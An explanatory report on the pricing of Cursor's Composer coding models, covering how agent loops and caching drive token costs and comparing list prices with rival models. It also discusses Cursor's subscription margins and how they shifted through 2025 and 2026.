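# Composer 2's pricing and why Cursor built its own coding models

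## What Cursor is and how coding agents are billed

Cursor is a code editor, a program for writing and changing code, with AI models built in. Anysphere, a San Francisco company that most people also call Cursor, makes it. Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger founded the company in 2022 while they were students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Sacra's company profile, *Cursor*. They built the editor by adding AI to VS Code, Microsoft's free editor, whose code anyone may copy and alter.

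Cursor offered its users models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which were all building or buying their own coding tools. In October 2025, Cursor began releasing its own models under the name Composer. Composer 2, the second generation, came out in March 2026 at a tenth of the published price of Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's leading model. The actual cost of using a model also depends on what the coding tool sends to it and how often.

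Cursor's early product mostly completed code. When a developer pressed the Tab key, the editor filled in the rest of the line or suggested the next edit. A chat panel let developers ask questions about their code and request changes. Cursor later added coding agents, which are models that work on a programming task in many steps, reading files, editing them and running commands. By 2026 agents were the main part of the product. Sacra reports that agents working on their own on remote machines produced more than 30% of the pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) that Cursor merged internally.

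By March 2026 Cursor had more than one million daily users and around 50,000 business customers, according to Bloomberg figures cited in The Decoder's *Cursor takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Composer 2*. These are probably minimums, since Fortune (2025) had already reported a million daily users as of earlier in 2025, and Contrary Research gave both numbers for December 2025.

The move from completion to agents changed the cost of serving Cursor's users. A completion takes one quick call to a model, while an agent calls a model repeatedly to answer a single message. Sacra notes that Cursor had trained specialised models for completion, which take in a lot of context and write relatively little.

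### One request, step by step

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the loop that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, runs when a developer asks it to do something like fix a failing test. Cursor employees have described the same loop on the company's user forum.

The harness, which is the software around the model that gives it tools and instructions and carries out its actions, first assembles a prompt. The developer's own sentence is usually a tiny part of this prompt. Before it come general instructions, descriptions of every tool the model may use, any rules the developer has set for the project, and a note of which folder the agent is in. The prompt also includes any files the developer has attached. The harness sends all this to the company that runs the model, where it counts as input tokens. A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, often a short word or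 part of one, and model companies bill by the token.

The model then writes text, called output tokens, which is either a message to the developer or a request for a tool, such as one to open the file that contains the test. The model cannot open the file itself, so the harness opens it, adds its text to the end of the conversation, and sends the entire conversation back, including the instructions, the tool descriptions, the developer's sentence, the model's request and the file. The model may then request a test run. The harness runs the test, adds the error message, and sends everything again. This loop repeats until the model writes a message to the developer instead of a tool request, which ends the turn.

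The harness has to resend everything, not just the changes, because the model can only use the text included in each call. In a thread on Cursor's forum, *Someone please explain*, a customer didn't understand why caching should cost anything. A Cursor employee explained that every tool call and every follow-up message is a separate call carrying the full context.

A turn can take a long time. Bolin says an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and according to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2*, the model can solve tasks that take hundreds of actions.

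### Why most of the input is cached

Suppose an agent needs ten calls. The first prompt is 20,000 tokens long, and each step adds 2,000 more for the model's tool request and the result.

| Call | Input sent | Already sent in the previous call | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2 | 22,000 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 24,000 | 22,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 38,000 | 36,000 | 2,000 |
| All ten calls | 290,000 | 252,000 | 38,000 |

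The conversation at the last call is only 38,000 tokens long, but the harness has sent 290,000 tokens in all, and 87% of them were repeats. Over twenty calls, it would send 780,000 tokens, and the share of repeats would rise to 93%. If the first prompt has *C* tokens and each step adds *g* tokens, *n* calls send a total of *nC* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so doubling the length of a job more than doubles what the harness sends.

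Caching keeps this affordable. If a new request begins with exactly the same text as an earlier one, the model company can reuse its earlier computation and start from where the texts diverge. It bills the repeated part as cached tokens, at a discount. Bolin explains that with caching, the computation grows roughly in proportion to the length of the conversation rather than its square.

The match must be exact from the first token onward, so caches are easy to break. An early version of Codex listed some of its tools in an inconsistent order, which was enough to lose the discount. Changing models mid-conversation also loses it. Cursor advises customers in *Understanding LLM Token Usage*, a guide on its forum, to switch models only in a new chat, because the new model's provider has none of the earlier steps in its cache and must process them as fresh input. This is a slight drawback for Cursor,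 since the choice of models was part of its appeal.

The resulting bills have confused customers. In the forum thread *Why does Cursor consume an absurd amount of cache read tokens?*, one user complained of 178,304 cached tokens for a very small change to one file. Another asked how a single prompt could use millions of tokens when the model could hold only 200,000 at once. This happens because the usage page adds up the tokens from every call. A Cursor employee gave the example of ten calls with the same 20,000 tokens of context, which appear as 20,000 input tokens and roughly 180,000 cached ones. The employee also tried sending just "hi" in a project with many tools and rules set up. It used 171 input tokens and 47,499 cached tokens, because the provider had kept the same opening text from other recent chats.

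Some users did not accept this and suspected that Cursor had started sending a lot of irrelevant code. The arithmetic shows why the totals must be large, but not whether those users were right, because a bloated first prompt would also be multiplied by the number of calls. The employee attributed the rise to one message now often triggering ten or more calls, where it used to trigger three or four.

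Across Cursor's whole business, 90% of tokens were cached, 7% were new input, 2.5% were cache writes and 0.6% were output. These figures come from Cursor's spring 2026 usage report, as cited by Gergely in *The Pulse*, an issue of the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter. A cache write is new text that the provider stores for later calls. Anthropic charges slightly more for cache writes than for ordinary input, while some other companies don't charge separately for them.

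At the Claude Opus 4.6 rates that the Cursor employee used in *Someone please explain*, a cached token costs a tenth as much as a new input token, a cache write costs 1.25 times as much, and an output token costs five times as much. If a new input token costs one unit, then for every 100 tokens in Cursor's mix, the cached tokens cost 9 units, the new input costs 7, and the cache writes and output cost about 3 each, for a total of 22. Without caching, the same 100 tokens would cost a little over 100 units. Caching therefore cuts the bill by a factor of between four and five at these rates, less than the tenfold saving Gergely mentions.

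The effect is even smaller in the employee's own example from that thread, where caching cuts the cost of a 20-step job from $150 to $65.75. But the example assumes that one token in eleven is output, which is far above the real share, and caching doesn't reduce the cost of output.

Cached tokens are cheap, but there are so many of them that they make up about two-fifths of the bill in this calculation. Output tokens have by far the highest price but account for only about a seventh. A comparison of models that quotes only input and output prices therefore leaves out the largest single item. The discount for cached tokens also varies by model. In Cursor's *Models & Pricing* list of November 2026, a cached token costs a twentieth as much as a new one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two-fifths as much for Composer 2.5.

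### Who pays for the tokens

A model's list price is its published price per million tokens, before any negotiated discount. Companies usually announce one price for input and one for output, and give the cached rate in a fuller table. Large buyers may pay less, but outsiders seldom learn how much less.

With pay-per-use, the customer's bill is the number of tokens multiplied by their prices, so heavy users pay more and every request brings the seller some money. With a subscription, the customer pays a fixed monthly fee that covers a certain amount of model use, called the included usage, before extra charges begin. In spring 2026, Cursor's Pro plan cost $20 a month. According to a Cursor reply in the forum thread *Auto+Composer is there a difference in those plan*, its included usage had two parts: $20 worth of usage of other companies' models, and a separate, more generous allowance for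 Composer and a mode called Auto.

Charging a fixed fee is difficult because some customers use far more than others. Cursor reported on its Insights Lab page in 2026 that the most active 10% of its users accounted for nearly two-thirds of all tokens over four weeks. These users were also much more likely to run several agents at once. A subscription business can absorb this if light users leave enough of their allowance unused, or if the allowance is small. Otherwise, the cost of serving heavy users uses up the fees that everyone else pays.

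Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service, including the cost of running models. If a customer pays $20 and the models cost $15, the gross margin is 25%. If the models cost $25, it is minus 25%, and each new customer like that adds to the loss. Gross margin excludes salaries and research, and companies usually leave out the cost of training new models too. The Decoder reported in March 2026 that Cursor's consumer subscriptions had negative margins and that its business contracts were subsidizing them.

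Cursor's direct cost is the model maker's charge when a customer uses a third-party model, and the cost of the computers that run the model when the customer uses Composer. If Composer is cheaper for Cursor, a subscription that loses money on third-party models can stop losing money, provided customers are willing to use it.

### The Composer models

According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Cursor built Composer 2 by further training Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A model used as a starting point in this way is called a base model. Kimi K2.5 is open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and train them further, subject to a licence.

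The harness matters here too, because Cursor makes both the harness and the model. When Cursor introduced the first Composer, it said it had trained the model with tools that included search across an entire codebase. A company that only rents models cannot train them to suit its harness in this way, though it can adjust the harness to suit them.

Cursor released the first Composer on 29 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *AI Coding Leader Cursor Says New Agent Fields Tougher Tasks*, 2025) and Composer 1.5 in February 2026. Composer 2 followed on 19 March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *Vibe coding startup Cursor launches programming-optimized Composer 2 model*, 2026), and Composer 2.5 on 18 May, according to ChatAI's *Cursor Unveils Composer 2.5 as AI Coding Tool Race Heats Up* (2026). On 14 August 2026, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, had completed its purchase of Cursor.

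## What Composer 2 costs and how that compares with its rivals

Cursor released Composer 2 in two versions. The standard version cost $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. Composer 2 Fast, which Cursor described as equally capable but faster, cost three times as much. The table compares these list prices with those of Composer 1.5, which Cursor had released a month earlier, and of the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models of the time.

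| March 2026, per million tokens | Input | Cached | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 |
| Composer 2 Fast | $1.50 | $0.35 | $7.50 |
| Composer 1.5 | $3.50 | $0.35 | $17.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $5.00 | $0.50 | $25.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15.00 |
| GPT-5.4, long contexts | $5.00 | not stated | $22.50 |

The Composer models' cached prices come from VentureBeat. The rivals' cached prices come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.4* page and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), an August price list that still listed Opus 4.6 at its March price.

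Composer 2's output price is $2.50, according to Cursor's announcement and its changelog entry, *Composer 2*. The Decoder's report on the release gave the same price in its text and price table, but its summary box listed $1.50. The wrong number probably came from the fast version, whose input price is $1.50. It would make Composer 2's output almost 17 times cheaper than Opus 4.6's.

At the correct prices, Opus 4.6 cost 10 times as much as standard Composer 2 for both input and output. GPT-5.4 cost 5 times as much for input and 6 times as much for output. Compared with Composer 2 Fast, Opus 4.6 cost only 3.3 times as much, and GPT-5.4 cost 1.7 to 2 times as much. Cursor made the fast version the default, so customers who didn't change their settings saved less.

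OpenAI charged its higher GPT-5.4 rates for any session with a prompt above 272,000 tokens. Composer 2 could take in only 200,000 tokens at once, so it matters little in practice that it looks nine or ten times cheaper at those rates. Anthropic had a similar surcharge in February, when the blogger Simon Willison reported that Opus 4.6 cost $10 and $37.50 for prompts above 200,000 tokens. By the time of The Decoder's March report, Anthropic charged the same rates for prompts of any length.

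### How cached tokens narrow the gap

Composer 2's price advantage was much smaller for cached tokens, which cost 40% as much as on Opus 4.6 and 80% as much as on GPT-5.4. Anthropic and OpenAI took 90% off the input price for repeated text, while Cursor took off only 60%.

Applying each model's prices to Cursor's overall token mix in spring 2026, when nine-tenths of tokens were cached, gives a rough average price. A million tokens in that mix cost $1.11 on Opus 4.6 and $0.24 on Composer 2. The Composer 2 total includes $0.18 for cached tokens, $0.05 for new input and cache writes (counted here as ordinary input), and less than $0.02 for output.

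The next table adds GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller model that OpenAI aimed at high-volume work. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 mini* page, it cost $0.75 for input, $0.075 for cached tokens and $4.50 for output.

| Model | A million tokens in Cursor's mix | Multiple of Composer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.17 | 0.7 |
| Composer 2 | $0.24 | 1 |
| Composer 2 Fast | $0.50 | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | $0.55 | 2.3 |
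| Composer 1.5 | $0.75 | 3.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $1.11 | 4.6 |

The price gap with Opus 4.6 shrinks from tenfold to less than fivefold, and the default fast version costs only about 9% less than GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 mini costs about a third less than standard Composer 2, even though its input and output prices are higher. Output has so little effect on the average that using the mistaken $1.50 output price would lower Composer 2's by less than a cent.

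These averages use the same mix of tokens for every model, but the real mix probably differs somewhat, since models vary in how much they write and how many steps they take. The averages also don't measure how well each model does the work, and a model with a lower price per token can still cost more per task if it needs many more tokens to finish.

### What the fast version buys

The fast version costs more but shortens the wait. Cursor's *Composer 2.5* page, which covers the next model in the series, recommends the fast version for interactive sessions, where a developer waits for the agent. Someone who leaves an agent working in the background benefits less from the speed and can save money with the standard version.

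Cursor measured speed in tokens per second from a snapshot of its own product's traffic on 18 March 2026. Its chart showed Composer 2 Fast producing more tokens per second than competing models at a lower price per output token, according to Tessl's *With Composer 2, Cursor targets longer coding tasks with lower pricing*. A single day's traffic is weak evidence for a ranking, and Cursor warned that speeds vary with each provider's capacity. The snapshot was also taken the day before the release, so Composer 2's traffic presumably came from staff and testers, and its servers may have been less busy than they were a week later.

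Generating tokens faster also doesn't shorten a job by the same proportion, because an agent spends some of its time running tests and other tools. In two outside tests of Composer 2.5, the fast version took roughly 30% less time than the standard one, and Cursor charged six times as much per token for it. Artificial Analysis' *Cursor’s Composer 2.5* (2026) reported an average of 6.7 minutes per task for the fast version and 9.3 for the standard one. Tessl's *We ran Composer 2.5 and 2.5 Fast across 11 skills* reported averages of 59 and 87 seconds. In Tessl's test the fast version also scored 0.6 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance, which fits Cursor's description of the two versions as equally capable.

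Cursor's rivals also charged heavily for speed. Anthropic offered an experimental version of Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times as fast. Willison gave its long-prompt price as $60 for input and $225 for output, which implies $30 and $150 for shorter prompts, or 20 times the price of Composer 2 Fast. Cursor's *Models & Pricing* lists GPT-5.4's fast mode as 15% faster at double the price, or $5 and $30, which is 3.3 to 4 times the price of Composer 2 Fast. Cursor's claim to undercut other fast models therefore holds for both.

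### Why the prices are not fully comparable

Companies split text into tokens differently, so a million tokens covers more text on some models than on others. Cursor wrote in a footnote to its announcement that Composer's tokens are similar in size to those of GPT models, but that Anthropic's are about 15% smaller. It adjusted the speeds and output prices in its chart for this difference. Code that takes 850,000 tokens on Composer 2 would take about a million on Opus 4.6, so Opus 4.6 cost nearly 12 times as much as standard Composer 2 for the same text.

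The difference has since grown. MetaCTO's *Claude API Pricing 2026* (2026) estimates that a million tokens hold about 555,000 words on Claude 4.7 and later models, compared with about 750,000 on earlier ones. Anthropic charged the same $5 and $25 for Opus 4.7 as for Opus 4.6, so the same text became about 35% more expensive. These estimates are rough and based on words, so the increase may be different for code. But Cursor also notes in its price list that Claude Sonnet 5 can need more tokens for the same input, because Anthropic updated its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens.

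Anyone could buy Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 by the token and build it into their own software, as Cursor did, but Cursor offered Composer 2 only within its own product, VentureBeat noted. Artificial Analysis found the same for Composer 2.5. Customers can now build agents on Composer 2.5 with Cursor's developer kit, according to Cursor's *Composer* page, but they still have to buy the model from Cursor. No other company sells it, so there is no competing price to show what the market would charge. Cursor also sets the price of the subscriptions that include Composer, so it could sell the tokens cheaply and earn the money from subscriptions.

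Cursor can also raise the price its customers pay for other companies' models. In November 2026, customers on its business plans paid an extra $0.25 per million tokens for most third-party models, but not for Cursor's own. The fee applied to cached tokens too, so it doubled the cached price of GPT-5.4 and raised that of Opus 4.6 by 50%. For Cursor's mix of tokens, the average price per million tokens rose from $1.11 to $1.36 for Opus 4.6 and from $0.55 to $0.80 for GPT-5.4.

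### Composer's prices before and after March 2026

VentureBeat calculated that Composer 2 was about 86% cheaper than Composer 1.5, and Composer 2 Fast about 57% cheaper. But Composer 1.5 cost more than the first Composer, which Token Plan, a site that collects AI prices, lists at $1.25 for input and $10 for output. On those figures, Cursor nearly tripled the input price in February before cutting it in March, and Composer 2 was 60% cheaper than the first Composer for input and 75% cheaper for output.

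The 86% figure also excludes cached tokens, whose price fell from $0.35 to $0.20 in the standard version and stayed at $0.35 in the fast one. For Cursor's mix of tokens, the standard version cost 68% less than Composer 1.5, and the fast version cost 33% less.

When Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May, it kept the standard price at $0.50 and $2.50 but doubled the fast price to $3 and $15. Cursor announced both prices in a forum post, *Composer 2.5 is now live!*, and argued that the fast version was still cheaper than the fast tiers of other leading models. The fast version remained the default, and its cached price rose to $0.50, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Handy AI pointed out in its newsletter review, *Model Drop* (2026), that most interactive users would therefore not pay the advertised standard price.

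The increase undid most of the March cut for anyone who kept the default. Composer 2.5 Fast cost 14% less than Composer 1.5 for input and output, but 43% more for cached tokens. With Cursor's mix of input, output and cached tokens, it averaged $0.83 per million tokens, about 10% more than Composer 1.5. Customers had to switch to the standard version to keep the savings.

### Prices in late 2026

Composer 2.5's prices had not changed by early December 2026, although Cursor had been renamed Grok Build on 30 November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*). Anthropic and OpenAI had replaced the models in the March comparison. The table uses prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8*, a product page that now covers Opus 5.5. Its last column uses the same spring mix and assumes that Anthropic still charges 1.25 times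 the input price for cache writes on Fable 5.2.

| Late 2026, per million tokens | Input | Cached | Output | In Cursor's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 | $0.50 | $0.20 | $2.50 | $0.24 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | $0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | $0.71 |
| Composer 2.5 Fast | $3.00 | $0.50 | $15.00 | $0.83 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | $1.23 |
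| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | $1.41 |

Opus 5.5 costs eight times as much as standard Composer 2.5 for input and output tokens, but the same for cached tokens. For Cursor's mix of input, output and cached tokens, Opus now costs 2.9 times as much as standard Composer, down from 4.6 times in March, mainly because of Anthropic's lower price for cached tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol costs about 1.5 times as much as standard Composer for the same mix.

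Composer 2.5 Fast, the default version, costs more than twice as much as GPT-6.2 Sol in this mix and slightly more than Opus 5.5. But Opus probably costs more than Composer for the same text, because its tokens are smaller. If Cursor's 15% and MetaCTO's estimate both hold for code, Opus 5.5 needs about 1.6 times as many tokens as Composer, which would raise its average to about $1.12.

Anthropic's fast mode has also become cheaper. Anthropic charges $8 and $40 to run Opus 5.5 up to 2.5 times as fast, compared with $30 and $150 for the fast mode of Opus 4.6. The new mode costs 2.7 times as much as Composer 2.5 Fast, whereas in March Anthropic's fast mode cost 20 times as much as Cursor's.

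In November, Cursor also offered models cheaper than Composer. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens on requests of up to 100,000 input tokens, a fifth of the standard Composer price. Grok 4.7, which Cursor trained jointly with SpaceX's AI division, cost more than standard Composer, at $2 for input and $6 for output, with cached tokens at $0.50.

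## The cost of reselling models made by competitors

For most of its history, Cursor bought tokens from other AI companies and resold them to programmers as part of a subscription. By 2025 it was losing money on its heaviest users, and it could not easily charge them more while two of its suppliers, Anthropic and OpenAI, offered them a cheap alternative.

### One subscriber in two different months

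If a customer on the $20 Pro plan uses only third-party models, their requests might cost Cursor $15 at the supplier's list price in a quiet month. Cursor keeps $5, a gross margin of 25%. The next month, the customer gives the agent bigger jobs, and their requests cost $60. The fee is still $20, so Cursor loses $40, a gross margin of minus 200%. Cursor needs the gross profit from eight customers having a quiet month to cover that loss.

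Even the quiet month has a low gross margin for a software company. Companies that sell software by subscription routinely have gross margins of 70% to 80%, according to *Cursor's Popularity Has Come at a Cost* (Dotan, 2025), an article in the Newcomer newsletter. On a $20 plan, that would leave $4 to $6 to cover the full cost of serving the customer.

A volume discount would reduce the loss but probably not eliminate it. Anthropic's business plans used to include discounts of 10% to 15% on token prices, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers*. With 15% off, $60 of use would cost Cursor $51, and it would still lose $31. Cursor was a far bigger buyer than most and may have negotiated better terms, but its terms are not public.

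### How agents widened the gap between users

When Cursor was mostly a code-completion tool, a customer's typing speed limited how much they could cost the company. Agents removed that limit because one message can set off dozens of model calls, even when the customer isn't watching. Sacra notes that Cursor 2.0 let a user run up to eight agents at once. A later feature, Automations, starts agents on a schedule or in response to events in other programs, such as Slack or GitHub.

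At the list price of Claude Opus 4.6, the ten-call job described earlier in the report costs about 36 cents before output, and a twenty-call version costs about 72 cents. A developer who asks for one ten-call job every working day uses less than $8 worth of input a month. One who runs several agents and completes twenty of the longer jobs a day uses about $300 worth. Both might be on the same $20 plan, and the second developer is using the product as Cursor advertises it.

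Cursor's own data shows similarly concentrated usage. If the most active 10% of users account for nearly two-thirds of all tokens, the average user in that group uses roughly 17 times as many tokens as the average user outside it.

Anthropic had the same problem with its business customers. Forrester argues that Anthropic's flat fee per user only made sense if most people used a small fraction of what they had paid for, and that agents and automated scripts consume far more than a person typing could. But a company that runs its own models loses less when it underestimates usage, because it pays only for the computing behind the extra tokens, while Cursor had to pay the supplier's price, which included the supplier's profit.

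### The pricing change of June 2025

Until mid-June 2025, Cursor's Pro plan included a fixed number of fast responses from the AI models. The number of responses is a poor measure of cost when a single response can involve a long chain of model calls. On 16 June, Cursor replaced this limit with $20 of model use a month, measured at the suppliers' token prices, according to TechBriefly's *Cursor AI coding tool apologizes for pricing changes* (2025).

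Many customers did not understand the change until they saw their bills. Some had used up the $20 without noticing and faced charges they had not expected. Cursor apologised in a forum notice, *Clarifying Cursor Pro Pricing*, and offered a full refund to anyone it had unexpectedly charged between 16 June and 4 July. Its chief executive, Michael Truell, said the company had handled the change badly.

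The new terms in the notice gave Pro customers unlimited code completion and unlimited use of Auto, the mode in which Cursor picks the model. They also included $20 of use of leading models at the suppliers' token prices, and customers could buy more "at cost". If the customer in the example pays for the extra use, the new terms work out as follows.

| Use at list price | Flat $20 fee: customer pays | Cursor's gross profit | New terms: customer pays | Cursor's gross profit |
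|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $20 | $5 | $20 | $5 |
| $60 | $20 | −$40 | $60 | $0 |

The customer now pays the $40 that Cursor used to lose, but Cursor still earns nothing from its busiest customers. It also earns nothing from a Pro customer who uses exactly $20 worth. Under these terms, Cursor can profit on third-party models only when customers leave part of their allowance unused or the supplier gives Cursor a discount.

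The change also left some of the risk with Cursor. Auto was still unlimited, so someone could use it all day for the same $20, although Cursor could choose a cheap model for them. In the same month, Cursor introduced Ultra, a $200 plan with 20 times as much usage as Pro. If the multiple applied to the $20 allowance, Ultra customers could use $400 worth of models for $200. Cursor would then lose money on any customer who used more than half of that allowance, unless it was paying well below list price.

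By 10 August, about eight weeks after the change, Cursor's gross margin was still negative overall, according to Dotan's sources. They said the margin varied from week to week, and that the largest losses came from individual developers who used their subscriptions very heavily. Much of the money Cursor lost went to Anthropic. Two months may be too short to judge a new pricing scheme, particularly one that began with refunds, but the losses continued into 2026.

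### What is known about Cursor's margins

The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2026 that Cursor's gross margin had "only recently turned positive", after being minus 23% in the quarter ending in January.

Sacra estimates that Cursor's annualized revenue was $1.2 billion at the end of 2025. (Annualized revenue is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so a fast-growing company has collected less than that over the past year.) At that rate, Cursor took in about $300 million in a quarter and spent about $370 million serving its customers, a loss of roughly $70 million before paying salaries or training any models.

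Cursor could afford to lose money for a while. In August 2025, it had about $1 billion in cash and was using up less than $10 million a month, according to Dotan, and Sacra reports that it raised another $2.3 billion that November. More seriously, growth did not fix the problem. At a margin of minus 23%, doubling its customers would have doubled Cursor's loss, whereas a normal software company would have spread its fixed costs over more customers.

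Several accounts agree that Cursor was losing money on consumer subscriptions. Dotan wrote that business customers had far better margins because they paid partly per user and partly by usage. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Code subscription may consume up to $5,000 in compute* reports that Forbes also attributed the losses to consumer subscriptions. Sacra does the same for April 2026, when it believes Cursor as a whole had reached a slight gross profit.

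An overall gross margin near zero can include large losses on some customers. Sacra estimates that large corporate buyers accounted for about 60% of Cursor's revenue. If their contracts earned a gross margin of 20%, the other 40% of revenue would need a margin of minus 30% to bring the total to zero. The actual margins for each group are not public, but profits from one group must roughly offset losses from the other if both parts of Sacra's account are right.

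Sacra credits the improvement to customers using Composer and to Cursor sending more requests to cheaper models. The timing fits, since The Decoder reported that by early March, about a month after its release, Composer 1.5 was the second most popular model on the platform and much cheaper for Cursor than Anthropic's large models. But corporate revenue was also growing, which would have raised the average margin even if nobody had used Composer. Sacra does not separate the two effects, and outsiders cannot.

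Sacra's figures are also inconsistent. *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, which Sacra published in June 2026, gives a gross margin close to minus 20%. This may just be an old number, since it is very near The Information's figure for the winter quarter, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the "slight" profit in April.

### Model costs booked as marketing

Gross margin also depends on what a company counts as a direct cost. The Information reported that some AI startups, including Cursor, record part of what they spend on running models as marketing. Presumably they see free or cheap use of a product as a way to win customers, like advertising.

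Suppose a company has $100 of revenue and spends $123 on models. Its gross margin is minus 23%. If it counts $30 of that spending as marketing, its direct costs fall to $93 and its gross margin becomes plus 7%, but its total spending and overall loss have not changed.

These numbers are only an illustration. Cursor has not made public how much it moved in this way, and it is unclear whether the minus 23% was calculated before or after the adjustment. If it was after, the true cost of serving customers was even higher. Comparisons between quarters are fair as long as the company keeps to the same method, so the move from minus 23% to a small profit probably reflects a real improvement. The claim that Cursor was profitable in April is weaker, because a change in classification could produce a slight profit.

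### Conflicting revenue figures

Published figures for Cursor's revenue vary a lot, partly because the company was growing so quickly that they could be badly out of date within weeks. One of the later figures comes from The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official, days after its record IPO*.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | $100 million | The Decoder, citing Forbes |
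| June 2025 | $500 million | Dotan |
| November 2025 | $1 billion | The Information |
| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | Sacra |
| Early March 2026 | over $2 billion | The Decoder, citing Forbes |
| March 2026 | $2.7 billion | The Information |
| May 2026 | $4 billion | Sacra |
| June 2026 | about $2.6 billion, business customers only | The Next Web |

The last two rows are compatible because The Next Web's figure covers business customers only. If large corporate buyers make up about 60% of a $4 billion total, they bring in $2.4 billion, which is close to that figure. Without the "business customers only" restriction, Cursor's revenue would appear to have fallen by a third in a month.

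Published accounts of SpaceX's securities filings contain little about Cursor's finances, so they don't settle these questions. SpaceX disclosed its option to buy Cursor in April 2026 and signed the final agreement in June, days after its shares began trading. That timing let it leave the details of Cursor's business out of its prospectus, according to PitchBook's *SpaceX x Cursor* (2026). The filing announcing the purchase gives the terms, including a price of $60 billion in SpaceX shares.

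After the purchase, Cursor's revenue became part of a much larger total. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reported that SpaceX's AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That total also includes revenue from Grok (SpaceX's own AI model) and the rent that other companies pay for SpaceX's computers. SpaceX owned Cursor for only the last 48 days of the quarter. At Sacra's estimate of $4 billion a year, Cursor would have brought in a little over $500 million in that time, or about 7% of the total, so a change in its margin would be very hard to detect from SpaceX's AI revenue.

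### Rival plans at a flat price

Individual programmers can get coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex through a flat monthly subscription. This put Cursor at a disadvantage, because it was paying list price for models that Anthropic and OpenAI could include in their own plans at any price they chose.

Suppose a model costs its maker a third of the list price to run. If a customer uses $60 worth through the maker's own $20 plan, the maker spends $20 on computing and breaks even. If the customer does the same work through Cursor's $20 plan, Cursor pays the maker $60 and loses $40, while the maker earns $40. Economists call this a margin squeeze, in which a supplier charges a rival more for an ingredient than it charges the public for a product made from that ingredient. A maker that prices its plan near its own costs to attract subscribers will produce the same result,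 even if it doesn't intend to harm the rival.

Cursor's managers apparently did not expect Claude Code to become a serious rival. According to Bao (鲍), Anthropic executives privately assured them before its release that it was more of a research project than a major commercial product. Bao's article, *“AI编程新贵”Cursor来时路*, was published on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn and draws on interviews with Cursor employees. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue had reached $2.5 billion, about $500 million more than Cursor's. Developers were posting on social media that they had cancelled Cursor and switched to Claude Code.

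The executives may well have meant what they said, since AI companies often fail to predict which of their products will sell. But it made little difference to Cursor, which was paying its largest model bills to a company that was taking its customers.

### The $5,000 estimate

In March 2026, The Decoder wrote that a $200-a-month Claude Code subscription could run up about $5,000 in "actual compute costs", and attributed the estimate to Cursor. If that were true, Anthropic would have been losing $4,800 a month on such a customer, and another company could have competed only if it could absorb similar losses.

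The original Forbes report gave two figures from different sources. The lower one came from an internal analysis at Cursor, which found that a subscriber to the $200 plan could use up to $2,000 in computing in 2025. The $5,000 figure, for early 2026, came from a person who had seen analyses of the company's spending on computing. Both figures are maximums, and the average subscriber may have used far less.

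The blogger Alderson made the main rebuttal in *No, it doesn't cost Anthropic $5k per Claude Code user*, arguing that the sources had confused Anthropic's retail prices with its costs. A heavy user could use $5,000 worth of tokens in a month at the list price of Opus 4.6, but Anthropic does not pay its own list price. PulseAugur, a site that publishes machine-written summaries, reports that he estimated the real cost at about $500.

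AI Productivity's *The Real Cost of Claude Code* follows the same argument and adds that such a person would have to use 150 to 200 million tokens a day, 95% of them cached. That agrees with the average price calculated earlier for Cursor's mix of tokens. At $1.11 per million on Opus 4.6, $5,000 buys 4.5 billion tokens, or 150 million a day for a month.

A twenty-call job of the kind described earlier uses 780,000 tokens, so this subscriber would be running about 190 of them a day, weekends included, or eight an hour around the clock. Someone running many agents in parallel could do that, but hardly anyone using Claude Code as an assistant would. At the same average price, a subscriber reaches $200 worth of tokens with about eight such jobs a day, which is plausible for a professional. Many subscribers may therefore use more than $200 worth of tokens at list prices, but only a small minority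 can be using 25 times that much.

How much Anthropic loses on the extreme user, if anything, depends on how far its running costs are below its list prices.

| Running cost as a share of list price | Cost of the $5,000 user | Anthropic's loss on the $200 plan | List-price use at which the plan breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | $5,000 | $4,800 | $200 |
| A third | $1,667 | $1,467 | $600 |
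| A tenth | $500 | $300 | $2,000 |

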